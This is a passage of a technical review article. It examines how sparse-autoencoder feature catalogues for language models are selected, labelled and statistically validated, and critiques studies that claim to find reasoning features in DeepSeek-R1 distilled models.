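# Feature Catalogues from Sparse Autoencoders: Statistical Selection, Semantic Validation and Evidence from One Model Family

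## How feature catalogues are made and what they claim

A feature catalogue is a list of internal parts of a language model, with a short description of what each part represents. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, make these lists with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a very large set of units, called features, with only a few active at a time. Some catalogues list every feature an SAE finds. Others list only the features that respond differently to two kinds of text, and present them as the parts of the model that handle reasoning, deception or emotion.

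A catalogue entry for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, might list layer 32, feature 157, a score of 0.6 and the label "reputation". The feature is a real one, mentioned in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), which presents a pipeline in which one language model labels the features of another.

A feature's number, such as 157, only identifies one unit in one SAE, which here has a dictionary of about 131,000 features. A second SAE trained on the same layer would also have a feature 157, but the two would very likely be unrelated.

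The score in this entry is a detection score, which measures how well a language model can use the label to guess which texts activate the feature. On a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, random guessing would score about 0.5, so 0.6 is a poor score for the label. Other catalogues print a measure of how far the feature separates two sets of text in the same place, and a high value on that measure is no evidence that the label is correct.

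Paulo and colleagues found that activating feature 157 makes the model produce words associated with reputation. They found no simple description of the texts that activate the feature; it activates where a reputation word is likely to come next. The label "reputation" therefore describes the feature's effect on the output fairly well, but is a bad description of what activates it. A reader can't tell from the entry which of the two the label describes.

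### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. Most of the SAEs discussed here work on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

Studying this activity one neuron at a time works badly because a single neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

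Training can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the model predicts that case perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for two inputs, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

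An SAE looks for directions in the activation space instead. Write x for the activation vector of one token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature i:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector of weights and cᵢ a learned offset; the maximum turns negative results into zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the n features:

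x̂ = b + f₁(x) w₁ + f₂(x) w₂ + … + fₙ(x) wₙ

The reconstruction is x̂, b is another learned offset, and wᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector that the feature adds when it is active. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖wᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its decoder direction and adds up the results. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the length factor, training could reduce the penalty almost to zero by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match, with no change in the reconstruction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses this version. Some newer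 SAEs enforce sparsity by keeping only the largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

The loss rewards directions that reconstruct activations using few features at a time. It has no term for meaning, so whether a person can understand those directions has to be assessed after training. Training also does not use a feature's effects on the model's output, so, as Bricken and colleagues point out, those effects can later serve as a check on the features.

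The reconstruction is also partial. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could lie outside the catalogue. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Bricken and colleagues remain agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

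### From two sets of text to a ranked list

Suppose a researcher wants to find the features for apology in customer-service emails. (This example and its numbers are invented.) The researcher collects a set of emails that apologise (set A) and a set that do not (set B), runs both through the model and the SAE, and records every feature's activation on every token.

Each email now needs one number per feature, usually the maximum or mean activation over its tokens. A feature that reaches 6.4 on one token of a 64-token email and stays at zero elsewhere has a maximum of 6.4 but a mean of only 0.1, so the mean can hide brief activations. It also rises with repetition. The maximum preserves brief activations, but longer emails have more chances of producing a high value. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a critical study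 of features said to encode reasoning, uses the maximum and cuts every text to 64 tokens to remove the difference in length.

The next step is to score each feature. If a feature's maximum activations are 1, 4, 4 and 7 in four emails from set A, and 0, 2, 3 and 3 in four from set B, the means are 4 and 2, and the mean difference is 2. The mean difference alone is hard to compare across features because some have much higher activations than others.

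Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing the mean difference by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much the values vary within each set:

d = (mean of A − mean of B) / s

s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts in sets A and B, and s₁² and s₂² their variances. In set A the squared distances from the mean are 9, 0, 0 and 9. They add up to 18, and dividing by 3 gives a variance of 6. In set B they are 4, 0, 1 and 1, for a variance of 2. The pooled variance is (3 × 6 + 3 × 2) / 6 = 4, so s = 2 and d = 2 / 2 = 1. By the usual convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Our feature has a large effect, on far too few emails to trust; Ma and colleagues draw 1,000 texts from each corpus.

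ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen email from set A has a higher activation than a randomly chosen email from the other set. The email from A has the higher activation in 13 of the 16 possible pairs here, so the score is 0.81. A feature that does not separate the sets scores 0.5, and one that separates them perfectly scores 1. Only the order of the activations matters, so a single very large one cannot dominate the score as it can dominate a mean.

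Unlike these scores, a feature's weight in a linear probe depends on which other features the probe includes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts which set a text belongs to from a weighted sum of feature activations, and the size of a feature's weight is its score. If two features fire on the same emails, one may get most of the weight and the other almost none. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, face this problem when searching for features behind, among other things, the civility of public comments at Californian council meetings. They standardise the activations, keep the 16 to 256 features with the largest mean differences, fit probes to them, and rank each feature by its median position across the fits.

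Finally, the researcher chooses a cut-off. Ma and colleagues keep the 100 features with the highest d. A cut-off by rank selects the full number of features however little the two sets differ, unless the researcher also requires a minimum effect size.

If the apology feature actually responds to the word "sorry", and weakly to "unfortunately", its mean difference is still 2, its d is still 1 and its AUC is still 0.81. Statistical selection cannot distinguish a feature for apologies from a feature for one word when the word and the apology occur in the same emails. The word is a confound, something besides the property under study that differs between the sets. Length, format and politeness are other confounds, and matching the sets for length does not control for "sorry".

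### How a label gets written

Nobody reads every feature in a catalogue of tens of thousands or more. Paulo and colleagues first collect activations over a sample of 10 million tokens. For each feature, they then show a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and the model writes a short description. They put the cost at $200 per million features.

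The choice of passages shown to the model strongly affects the label it writes. If it sees only the strongest examples, the label tends to fit them closely but miss much of the rest of the feature's range. Passages drawn evenly from weak to strong activations can produce a label too broad to be useful. Paulo and colleagues also expect their method to do badly on features that depend on long stretches of text, because 32 tokens are too few to show them. This is a problem for studying deception or reasoning, which often extend beyond a single sentence.

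*The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) adds contrast by giving the labelling model equal numbers of passages where the feature is active and where it is inactive, and asking it to describe what the first group has and the second lacks. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) uses no labelling model and names each feature by the five tokens on which it activated most strongly. A list of tokens is a weaker claim than a description. Readers who see a feature listed as "sorry, apologies, regret" will rightly be more cautious about what it represents than if it were listed as "apology".

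Good practice includes checking labels on fresh passages. Detection, the test behind the 0.6 above, works on whole passages. Fuzzing, also from Paulo and colleagues, tests whether particular tokens have been marked correctly. A label that names the right tokens but misses the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so using both tests is more informative than using either alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that scoring the descriptions of 540 features cost $45, compared with $5 for writing them.

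Testing a label on fresh passages from the same kind of text does not remove confounds, because the fresh passages contain them too. If a feature responds to the word "sorry", and nearly every email containing that word is an apology, the label "apology" will predict the feature's activations very well and score highly. The test catches careless labels but misses errors that the collection of texts never exposes. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of tool use by AI agents, rightly describes its own labels as short aids to interpretation that do not settle what a feature is.

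### A selection rule with no test of meaning

Some selection rules choose features without comparing two sets of text. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) study six methods for training models on human or machine preferences. For each of three base models, they select as the "anchor feature" the one with the highest average activation over all the prompts. They then use the base model's SAE to measure the same feature in the versions that the six methods produce.

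High average activation is a strange criterion for choosing features of interest, because a feature that activates on nearly any text will also meet it. To guard against this, Sinha and colleagues exclude special tokens, template positions and tokens that recur across many prompts. They add that the final anchors are relevant to alignment, for example because they separate preferred from rejected answers, but they report no score for that separation. They also do not label any of the three anchors or test what it responds to.

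The feature numbers are also doubtful. The stated dictionary has 4,096 features, but the anchors are numbered 15132, 6910 and 10154, so either the size or the numbering must belong to another dictionary.

The anchor can still help show whether training has changed something in a model, even if we don't know what the anchor represents. In the Llama and Qwen models, its activation falls after training with ORPO, one of the six methods, which is some evidence of change along that direction. Showing that ORPO had weakened the model's representation of what people prefer would require another kind of evidence. Sinha and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic rather than causal.

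### Four claims in one entry

An entry in a catalogue can make up to four claims, and authors do not always say which they intend:

1. The feature discriminates: its activations differ between the two sets of text.
2. The feature means what its label says.
3. The feature causes the behaviour that its label names.
4. The feature exists in other models.

Selection scores address the first claim. Testing it requires texts that were not used to select the features, and a comparison with what chance would produce when the list is chosen from thousands of features.

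The second needs semantic validation, which means testing for the meaning separately from whatever usually accompanies it. A feature for apology should be inactive on text that has the word without the meaning ("the roads are in a sorry state") and active on text that has the meaning without the word ("please forgive the delay, which was our fault"). Templeton and colleagues draw a related distinction between specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active when the concept is present. They found sensitivity harder to measure because it is difficult to generate texts about a concept without bias. Labels written from activating texts are mostly evidence of specificity, so a feature can be labelled "apology" even if it is inactive on most apologies.

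Testing the third claim requires intervening on the model. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activations during a run and observes the output. A variant called clamping fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value. In ablation, the researcher removes the feature's contribution and measures what changes. Steering shows how the direction can affect the output, sometimes at strengths well beyond the feature's normal range. Templeton and colleagues, for example, clamp one feature at ten times its highest observed activation. Ablation comes closer to showing whether the model relies on the feature in ordinary use, though a null result may only mean that other features carry the same information.

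Steering results also need care. Paulo and colleagues note that a strong enough intervention is trivially easy to interpret, since it can force the same output every time, so they compare interventions at equal strength. An effect on output also does not establish the second claim. Pushing the "sorry" feature might well produce apologetic emails, because emails that contain "sorry" tend to be apologies. Conversely, feature 157 has a clear effect on output but no simple description of its inputs.

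A feature can also respond to a topic without contributing to the related behaviour. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of features for lying or deception, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A feature might respond to every lie in a detective novel, however it is worded, and have no part in the model's own false statements. The label "deception" would then be accurate in one sense, but probably not the sense a worried reader has in mind.

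The fourth claim needs evidence from other models, and how many it needs depends on how closely they are related. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share architecture, tokeniser and much of their training data or recipe, such as Gemma or Llama. Agreement between two sizes of Gemma is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between models from different families. Researchers also often use an SAE suite, a published set of SAEs trained by one recipe, such as Gemma Scope or Llama Scope, and a pattern found throughout one suite may be partly due to that recipe. A claim about language models in general should hold across different families and different suites.

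A circuit is a set of model components and the connections between them that carries out a task. A catalogue supplies at most a list of candidate components, so a claim to have found a circuit also needs interventions on the connections. Bricken and colleagues take their results to suggest that features have some existence beyond individual models, an idea called universality. That hypothesis is about many models, so no single catalogue can establish it, however well labelled.

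## Testing a feature list against chance

Chance alone can produce a long list of features. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, none of which is related to the difference between set A and set B. A researcher tests each feature and keeps those with a p-value below 0.01. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature is unrelated, so each feature has a 1% chance of passing. On average, about 164 will pass (16,384 × 0.01). That is enough to fill a catalogue, and a language model will write a label for each one.

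The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of even one false discovery below 1% would require p-values below 0.01 / 16,384, or about 0.0000006. This is very strict for a researcher who wants a list of candidates and can tolerate a few mistakes. Researchers in many fields instead control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features. If 400 features pass at 0.01 and about 164 would be expected to pass by chance, then around 41% of the list is probably false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the FDR within a chosen level by making the cut-off depend on the length of the list. For an FDR of 10%, a list of 100 features is acceptable only if the hundredth smallest p-value is at most 0.1 × 100 / 16,384, or about 0.0006.

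Chance can produce larger effect sizes when there are fewer texts. For a feature with no real effect, Cohen's d has a standard error of about √(2/n), where n is the number of texts in each set, and the largest of 16,384 such values will be roughly four standard errors above zero. With 20 texts in each set, the largest d will be more than 1. With the 1,000 texts per corpus that Ma and colleagues use, it will be about 0.18, which is below the conventional threshold for a small effect. Chance could therefore plausibly explain a catalogue built on a few dozen prompts, but it is unlikely to explain large effects measured on thousands of texts.

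In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, without correction for multiple testing, found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, a language model from Google, with all its weights set at random. Given 300 sentences from film reviews, the random network still has internal components that correlate with positive or negative sentiment at p below 0.05. Correcting for multiple testing should remove these correlations.

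### Building a knockoff copy

SAE features often overlap, so a researcher may also want to know whether a feature adds information that the others lack. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses both problems with Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that makes an artificial copy of every feature. Each copy relates to the other features just as the original does, but it provides no information about the label beyond what the original features provide. The method drops any feature that predicts the label no better than its copy.

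The model is Pythia-70M, a small open research model, with an existing SAE of 32,768 features on the residual stream at layer 3. The task is to classify 4,096 film review sentences from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, as positive or negative. The method requires estimating how every feature varies with every other, and 4,096 sentences are too few to do this for 32,768 features. Enkhbayar therefore keeps only the 512 features with the highest average activation, dropping 98% of the dictionary before any testing.

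Write z for the row of 512 feature activations on one sentence, with each feature's mean subtracted, and Σ for the matrix of their variances and covariances. The knockoff copy is:

z̃ = z − s zΣ⁻¹ + u

Here s is a positive constant and u is random Gaussian noise with covariance 2sI − s²Σ⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The copies then have the same variances and covariances among themselves as the originals. Each copy also has the same covariance with every other original feature as its own original does, but its covariance with its own original is s less than that original's variance. For a single feature with variance 1 and s = 0.95, the copy is 0.05 times the original plus noise of variance 0.9975, so it is nearly independent of the original.

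With 512 features, s often has to be smaller. Enkhbayar sets it to 0.95 or twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, whichever is less. That eigenvalue is close to zero when some features nearly duplicate others, so the copies stay close to their originals and the test has little power to tell them apart. Neither s nor the copies depend on the sentiment labels.

Next, a logistic regression predicts the sentiment of each sentence from all 1,024 columns, originals and copies together, with a penalty that pushes weak weights to zero. The importance statistic for feature j compares the sizes of its two weights:

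Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

If a feature has weight 0.9 and its copy 0.2, W is 0.7. If the feature has nothing to add, the original and the copy are interchangeable, and W is as likely to be −0.3 as 0.3. The features with strongly negative W therefore give an estimate of how many useless features have equally large positive values. The selection rule, known as knockoff+, uses the smallest threshold t for which

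(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the target FDR. Enkhbayar sets q to 0.1 and gets a threshold of 0.158, which 129 of the 512 features reach. At most 11 features can have had a W of −0.158 or below, since (1 + 11) / 129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would have pushed the ratio over 0.1.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns association between the features and the sentiment label. Enkhbayar notes that the method does not explain what the selected features represent, that association with the task does not imply causal importance, and that the results come from one layer of one model. Future work would need to test whether a feature that is "real" for sentiment is also real for another task.

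Even within these limits, an FDR of 10% is only an average over many repetitions of the procedure. It allows for about 13 false discoveries in a list of 129, and any particular list may contain more. The guarantee therefore doesn't support Enkhbayar's suggestion that researchers can report "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives".

The guarantee also requires the copies to match the full distribution of the features, but Enkhbayar uses a Gaussian approximation. SAE activations fit it poorly because they are never negative and often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-ranked features is active on only 5.2% of the inputs, and a Gaussian copy of it would be negative about half the time and almost never exactly zero. Enkhbayar mentions the approximation in the abstract, but in the list of contributions wrongly claims a guarantee that doesn't assume normality. Because of the approximation,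 the 10% figure is best read as a target rather than a guarantee.

Rejection by the knockoff procedure does not show that a feature is noise or a spurious correlation, although Enkhbayar concludes this about the 383 rejected features, 75% of those tested. A procedure that limits false discoveries can miss any number of true ones. Knockoffs also test what a feature adds once the others are known, so two features that both respond to "dull" could split the weight between them and both miss the threshold. Luck alone should produce some strongly negative values, and the threshold depends on counting them, so Enkhbayar is wrong to call the most negative features "misleading".

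The remaining evidence adds little. The selected features have an average W 5.4 times the average magnitude of W among the rejected ones, but the procedure selected them for having a high W. The classifier reached its 77.4% accuracy on the same sentences it was trained on.

Knockoffs are a clear improvement on keeping every feature that correlates with the label. But even if their guarantee held perfectly, a feature that responds only to the word "dull" could pass with a high W, because reviews containing that word really are more often negative.

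### SAEs on untrained networks

Luck in the choice of texts is only one way to get a misleadingly impressive result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes it from harder cases, in which an effect is large relative to chance but no larger than the same analysis finds in a network with random weights. For example, a probe on the randomised BERT predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been fitted to. The network had learned nothing, but "awful" and "wonderful" still entered it as different vectors, and random layers do not erase the difference.

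Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, carried out this comparison for SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and then on several networks with the same architecture:

- the model as it was before its first training step;
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance;
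- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model and leave it);
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that even the same word never looked the same twice.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. It then took the fuzzing test, in which it judged whether the right tokens had been marked. In the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks did worse relative to the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on ten times as much text for two of the models and got similar results.

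At layer 20 of a fully randomised network, one feature's strongest examples are all the token "Stark", in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The labelling model described it as "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". At layer 12 of another random network, the label for a feature that responds to the word "small" covers adjectives of size in general and nouns for anything whose size is being discussed. Neither network's weights encode anything about authority or size, so these concepts came from the labelling model.

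Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why an untrained network has features that are so easy to label. The first is that language is already sparse, since any one word is absent from most texts, and a random network can preserve that sparsity. If a vector is the sum of a few directions from a large set, multiplying it by a random matrix gives the sum of a few corresponding new directions, which an SAE can still find. The second is that a random network may make its inputs sparser. They found some support for both explanations in toy models but did not settle which matters more.

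In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one contributor blamed the evaluation method for this result and offered to bet that features from a trained model would be much better. Another pointed out that the published examples from random networks were single-token features, which are the easiest kind to label because "activates on this token" is a simple rule to apply. The same contributor noted that Bricken and colleagues had already made the comparison in 2023, when they trained an SAE on a random one-layer model. They found many single-token features, and others that they could not interpret sensibly.

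The replies are mostly right, and Heap and colleagues' own data support them. They measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. This spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features, but stayed low in the random networks. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores cannot show whether SAEs find learned features in trained models.

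This is still a serious problem for a catalogue that relies on those scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of features from a trained network get a good label score, and 76% of features from an untrained one do. A good score then multiplies the odds that a feature reflects something learned by only 0.80 / 0.76, or about 1.05. It is still evidence that the label predicts when the feature activates. But Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that it is hard to separate how well the labels were written and graded from how interpretable the features are.

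### Random directions in a trained model

A null comparison can also keep the trained model and put the random weights in the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The frozen-decoder version keeps its random decoder directions throughout training. The frozen-encoder version keeps its random encoder weights and learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen-decoder version can change its decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

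The headline figures put the random versions almost level with the ordinary SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for label scores, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The editing test replaces feature values to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others alone, such as the language people speak there. The headline takes the best random version for each test, however. The fuller results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs, show that no single version keeps up on everything:

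| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Single-feature probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Some of these gaps are too small to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE from the same layer of the same model five times with different random seeds, and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable: 0.016 for label scores and 0.035 for single-feature probing. As a rough guide, the headline gap of 0.03 in label scores is small but probably real, and the gap of 0.03 in probing could be noise. Across their tables, Korznikov and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage for the ordinary SAE in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of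 30 editing comparisons. Training usually helps, but much less than one would hope if these tests measured the discovery of real features.

The soft-frozen decoder can also learn meaningful directions while staying close to its random start. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start and 0.6 with a meaningful direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its encoder can learn freely too. The frozen encoder is a cleaner test because random weights determine most of what activates each feature. It still scores 0.64 on probing, where chance is 0.50, and about 30% of its features have label scores above 0.7.

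The probing test begins as many catalogues do, by choosing the feature whose mean activation differs most between two sets of text. Korznikov and colleagues argue that with tens of thousands of features, some will line up with any concept "by chance". Corrections for multiple testing don't address this kind of chance. The trained model's activations contain information about sentiment or topic, and a few of 73,728 random patterns will happen to capture it. Such a feature would keep separating positive from negative reviews as the researcher collected more of them, so its p-value would shrink. A catalogue could include it with high statistical confidence even though the SAE had learned almost nothing about when it should activate.

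Korznikov and colleagues criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs but state that their work is not a verdict against SAEs. Their baselines are also useful for testing catalogues. If a random dictionary yields a list with equally good scores, those scores are weak evidence of what training the SAE contributed.

### When the association is real and the label is wrong

Comparison with an untrained network can expose some confounds. With enough emails, the "sorry" feature from the apology example would pass any correction for multiple testing. But an untrained network would probably also have a feature for the word "sorry", with a similar score, which would be a good reason to doubt that the original feature represents apology.

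A feature for polite, formal writing could be mistaken for an apology feature, and this mistake would be harder to catch. The feature responds to many different words, so an untrained network is unlikely to have anything like it. Its association with apologetic emails is real and would appear again in a new sample. It would probably also pass a knockoff test, unless the researcher had also tested a better apology feature from the same SAE. But it would be active on a courteous thank-you letter and inactive on "my bad, will fix". Features for stock phrases or the format of a question can mislead in the same way. Correcting for chance will not reveal these mistakes, but semantic validation could.

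## Features said to encode reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Most of this literature uses DeepSeek-R1 as its example. In its chains of thought, R1 often reconsiders what it has written and begins sentences with "wait" or "but". In 2025 several groups used text of this kind to look for features that represent the reasoning itself. R1 uses words like "wait" and "but" wherever it reasons, so they are a confound, as "sorry" was in the apology emails.

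### From ten words to 46 features

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2026, first released in 2025), Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues deliberately started from words. They compared R1's chains of thought with reference solutions to the same problems and listed the words that R1 uses much more often. After removing words that are common in books, they chose ten that they associate with uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They give "perhaps", "alternatively" and "however" as examples of such words.

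Their model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on R1's output. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 and gave each feature a ReasonScore:

ReasonScoreᵢ = pᵢ Hᵢ^0.7 − qᵢ

Here pᵢ is feature i's share of all feature activation near the ten words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and qᵢ is its share everywhere else. Hᵢ measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all ten equally. A feature that responds only to "wait" has an H of 0, so it cannot score above zero. A feature that responds equally to two of the words has an H of log 2 / log 10, or 0.30, which the exponent turns into a factor of 0.43.

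The researchers kept the 200 highest-scoring features, read examples of each, and judged that 46 of the features showed uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

The factor H screens out features that respond to only one word, but a feature for hesitant phrasing in general would be active near most of the ten words and score very well. The choice of words has the same weakness, because the reference solutions also contain reasoning, in a polished form. The words that set R1's text apart from those solutions are marks of thinking aloud, and reasoning can be written without them.

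Better evidence comes from comparing the model before and after its reasoning training. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the original Llama model with ordinary text, then continued its training on reasoning text, on the reasoning model, or on both. They counted a feature as present if an SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. None of the 46 features was present in the original SAE or after changing only the model, and 4% were present after changing only the text. Changing both raised the figure to 60% or 51%, depending on which was changed first.

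The original Llama model mostly lacked these features when it processed the same reasoning text, so the training probably changed something. But that training taught the model R1's writing style as well as its problem solving, so a feature related to style, such as one that helps produce the next "wait", could also appear only after training.

### What happened when researchers steered the features

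While the model answered questions, Galichin and colleagues next added each feature's decoder direction, scaled to twice the feature's maximum activation. AIME 2024 has 30 competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond has difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table gives accuracy by majority vote over four answers, with the average number of thinking tokens in brackets.

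| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12,400) | 93.2% (3,900) | 50.0% (7,900) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12,000) | 95.0% (3,600) | 53.0% (7,500) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14,100) | 94.0% (4,700) | 51.0% (9,000) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14,700) | 95.4% (4,100) | 52.0% (8,500) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11,100) | 93.0% (3,400) | 46.5% (6,700) |

The abstract reports a gain of 2.2% and reasoning traces that are 20.5% longer, but these figures come from different features. Steering feature 4395 raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.2 points, while steering feature 16778 lengthened the traces by 20.5% and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. The paper also claims that seven of the ten steered features consistently improved both accuracy and reasoning depth, but only five of the seven features in its results table raised both accuracy and trace length on all three benchmarks. Steering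 feature 61104 produced the largest gain on AIME but shortened the traces.

The way the features were selected makes the gains look better than they are. Nine of the ten had already raised accuracy on MATH-500 by at least half a point in a preliminary run over all 46. Half a point is two or three problems out of 500, and repeated runs of the same model could easily differ by that much. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) has a cleaner design, with the feature and steering strength chosen on a validation set and then fixed for the tests.

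On AIME, the rise from 53.3% to 66.7% means solving 20 of 30 problems instead of 16, and a score near 53% on that many problems has a sampling error of about nine percentage points. Every feature in the table beats the baseline there, even 3942, which does worse on the other two benchmarks. All the features share one baseline, so a single unlucky baseline run could produce that pattern. The main text doesn't compare these features with randomly chosen ones, which would have helped to settle the matter.

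Other groups report similar effects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, found that steering an SAE feature in the same distilled model lengthened its reasoning and raised accuracy by 3.34% and 4.80% on two sets of mathematics questions. On a third set the gain was 1.72%, and the other two models they tested did not improve significantly on that set. Ma and colleagues, whose critique is discussed below, group this paper with *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025), by Chen, Plaat and van Stein. They describe Chen, Plaat and van Stein's method as a contrast between two kinds of text, and credit this line of work with showing that steering can lengthen reasoning and increase the model's confidence.

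*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) makes claims about steering vectors rather than SAE features. Steering vectors are directions that researchers can extract from a model's activations without an SAE. Venhoff and colleagues added or subtracted these vectors in several DeepSeek distilled models to make behaviours such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty more or less common. A critique of SAE features does not directly affect that result.

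*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that steering feature 30939, in an SAE on layer 15 of the distilled Llama model, improved accuracy on reasoning tasks. The study compared the effect with that of randomly selected features. The feature is labelled as a discourse marker for surprise, realisation or acknowledgment, with no mention of reasoning. So a feature for saying "oh!" can help a model to reason. This is plausible because a model that has just written "oh!" or "wait" has to continue the text, and a correction is a natural continuation. This explanation fits the steering gains in the 2025 papers as well as a feature for reasoning does.

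### Three criteria and a large set of candidates

Ma and colleagues ask whether features chosen by contrast deserve the label "reasoning". They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

1. It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
2. It is not activated by text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
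3. Its activation stays about the same when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary, tone or presentation and keeps the logic.

The reasoning text comes from s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with chains of thought by Gemini and DeepSeek-R1, and General Inquiry, a set of about 6,000 questions on many subjects with written-out reasoning. The comparison text comes from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other writing.

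Each configuration combines one model, one layer and one reasoning corpus. The features selected in each are the 100 with the highest Cohen's d among those with a d of at least 0.3, an AUC of at least 0.6 and a p-value of at most 0.01 after Bonferroni correction. In one configuration of Gemma 2 9B, only 78 features met these conditions. Across the 14 main configurations, the mean d of the selected features ranges from 0.675 to 1.043. The selected features are good candidates by the statistical standards of most catalogues.

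### Why sparsity might favour the cue

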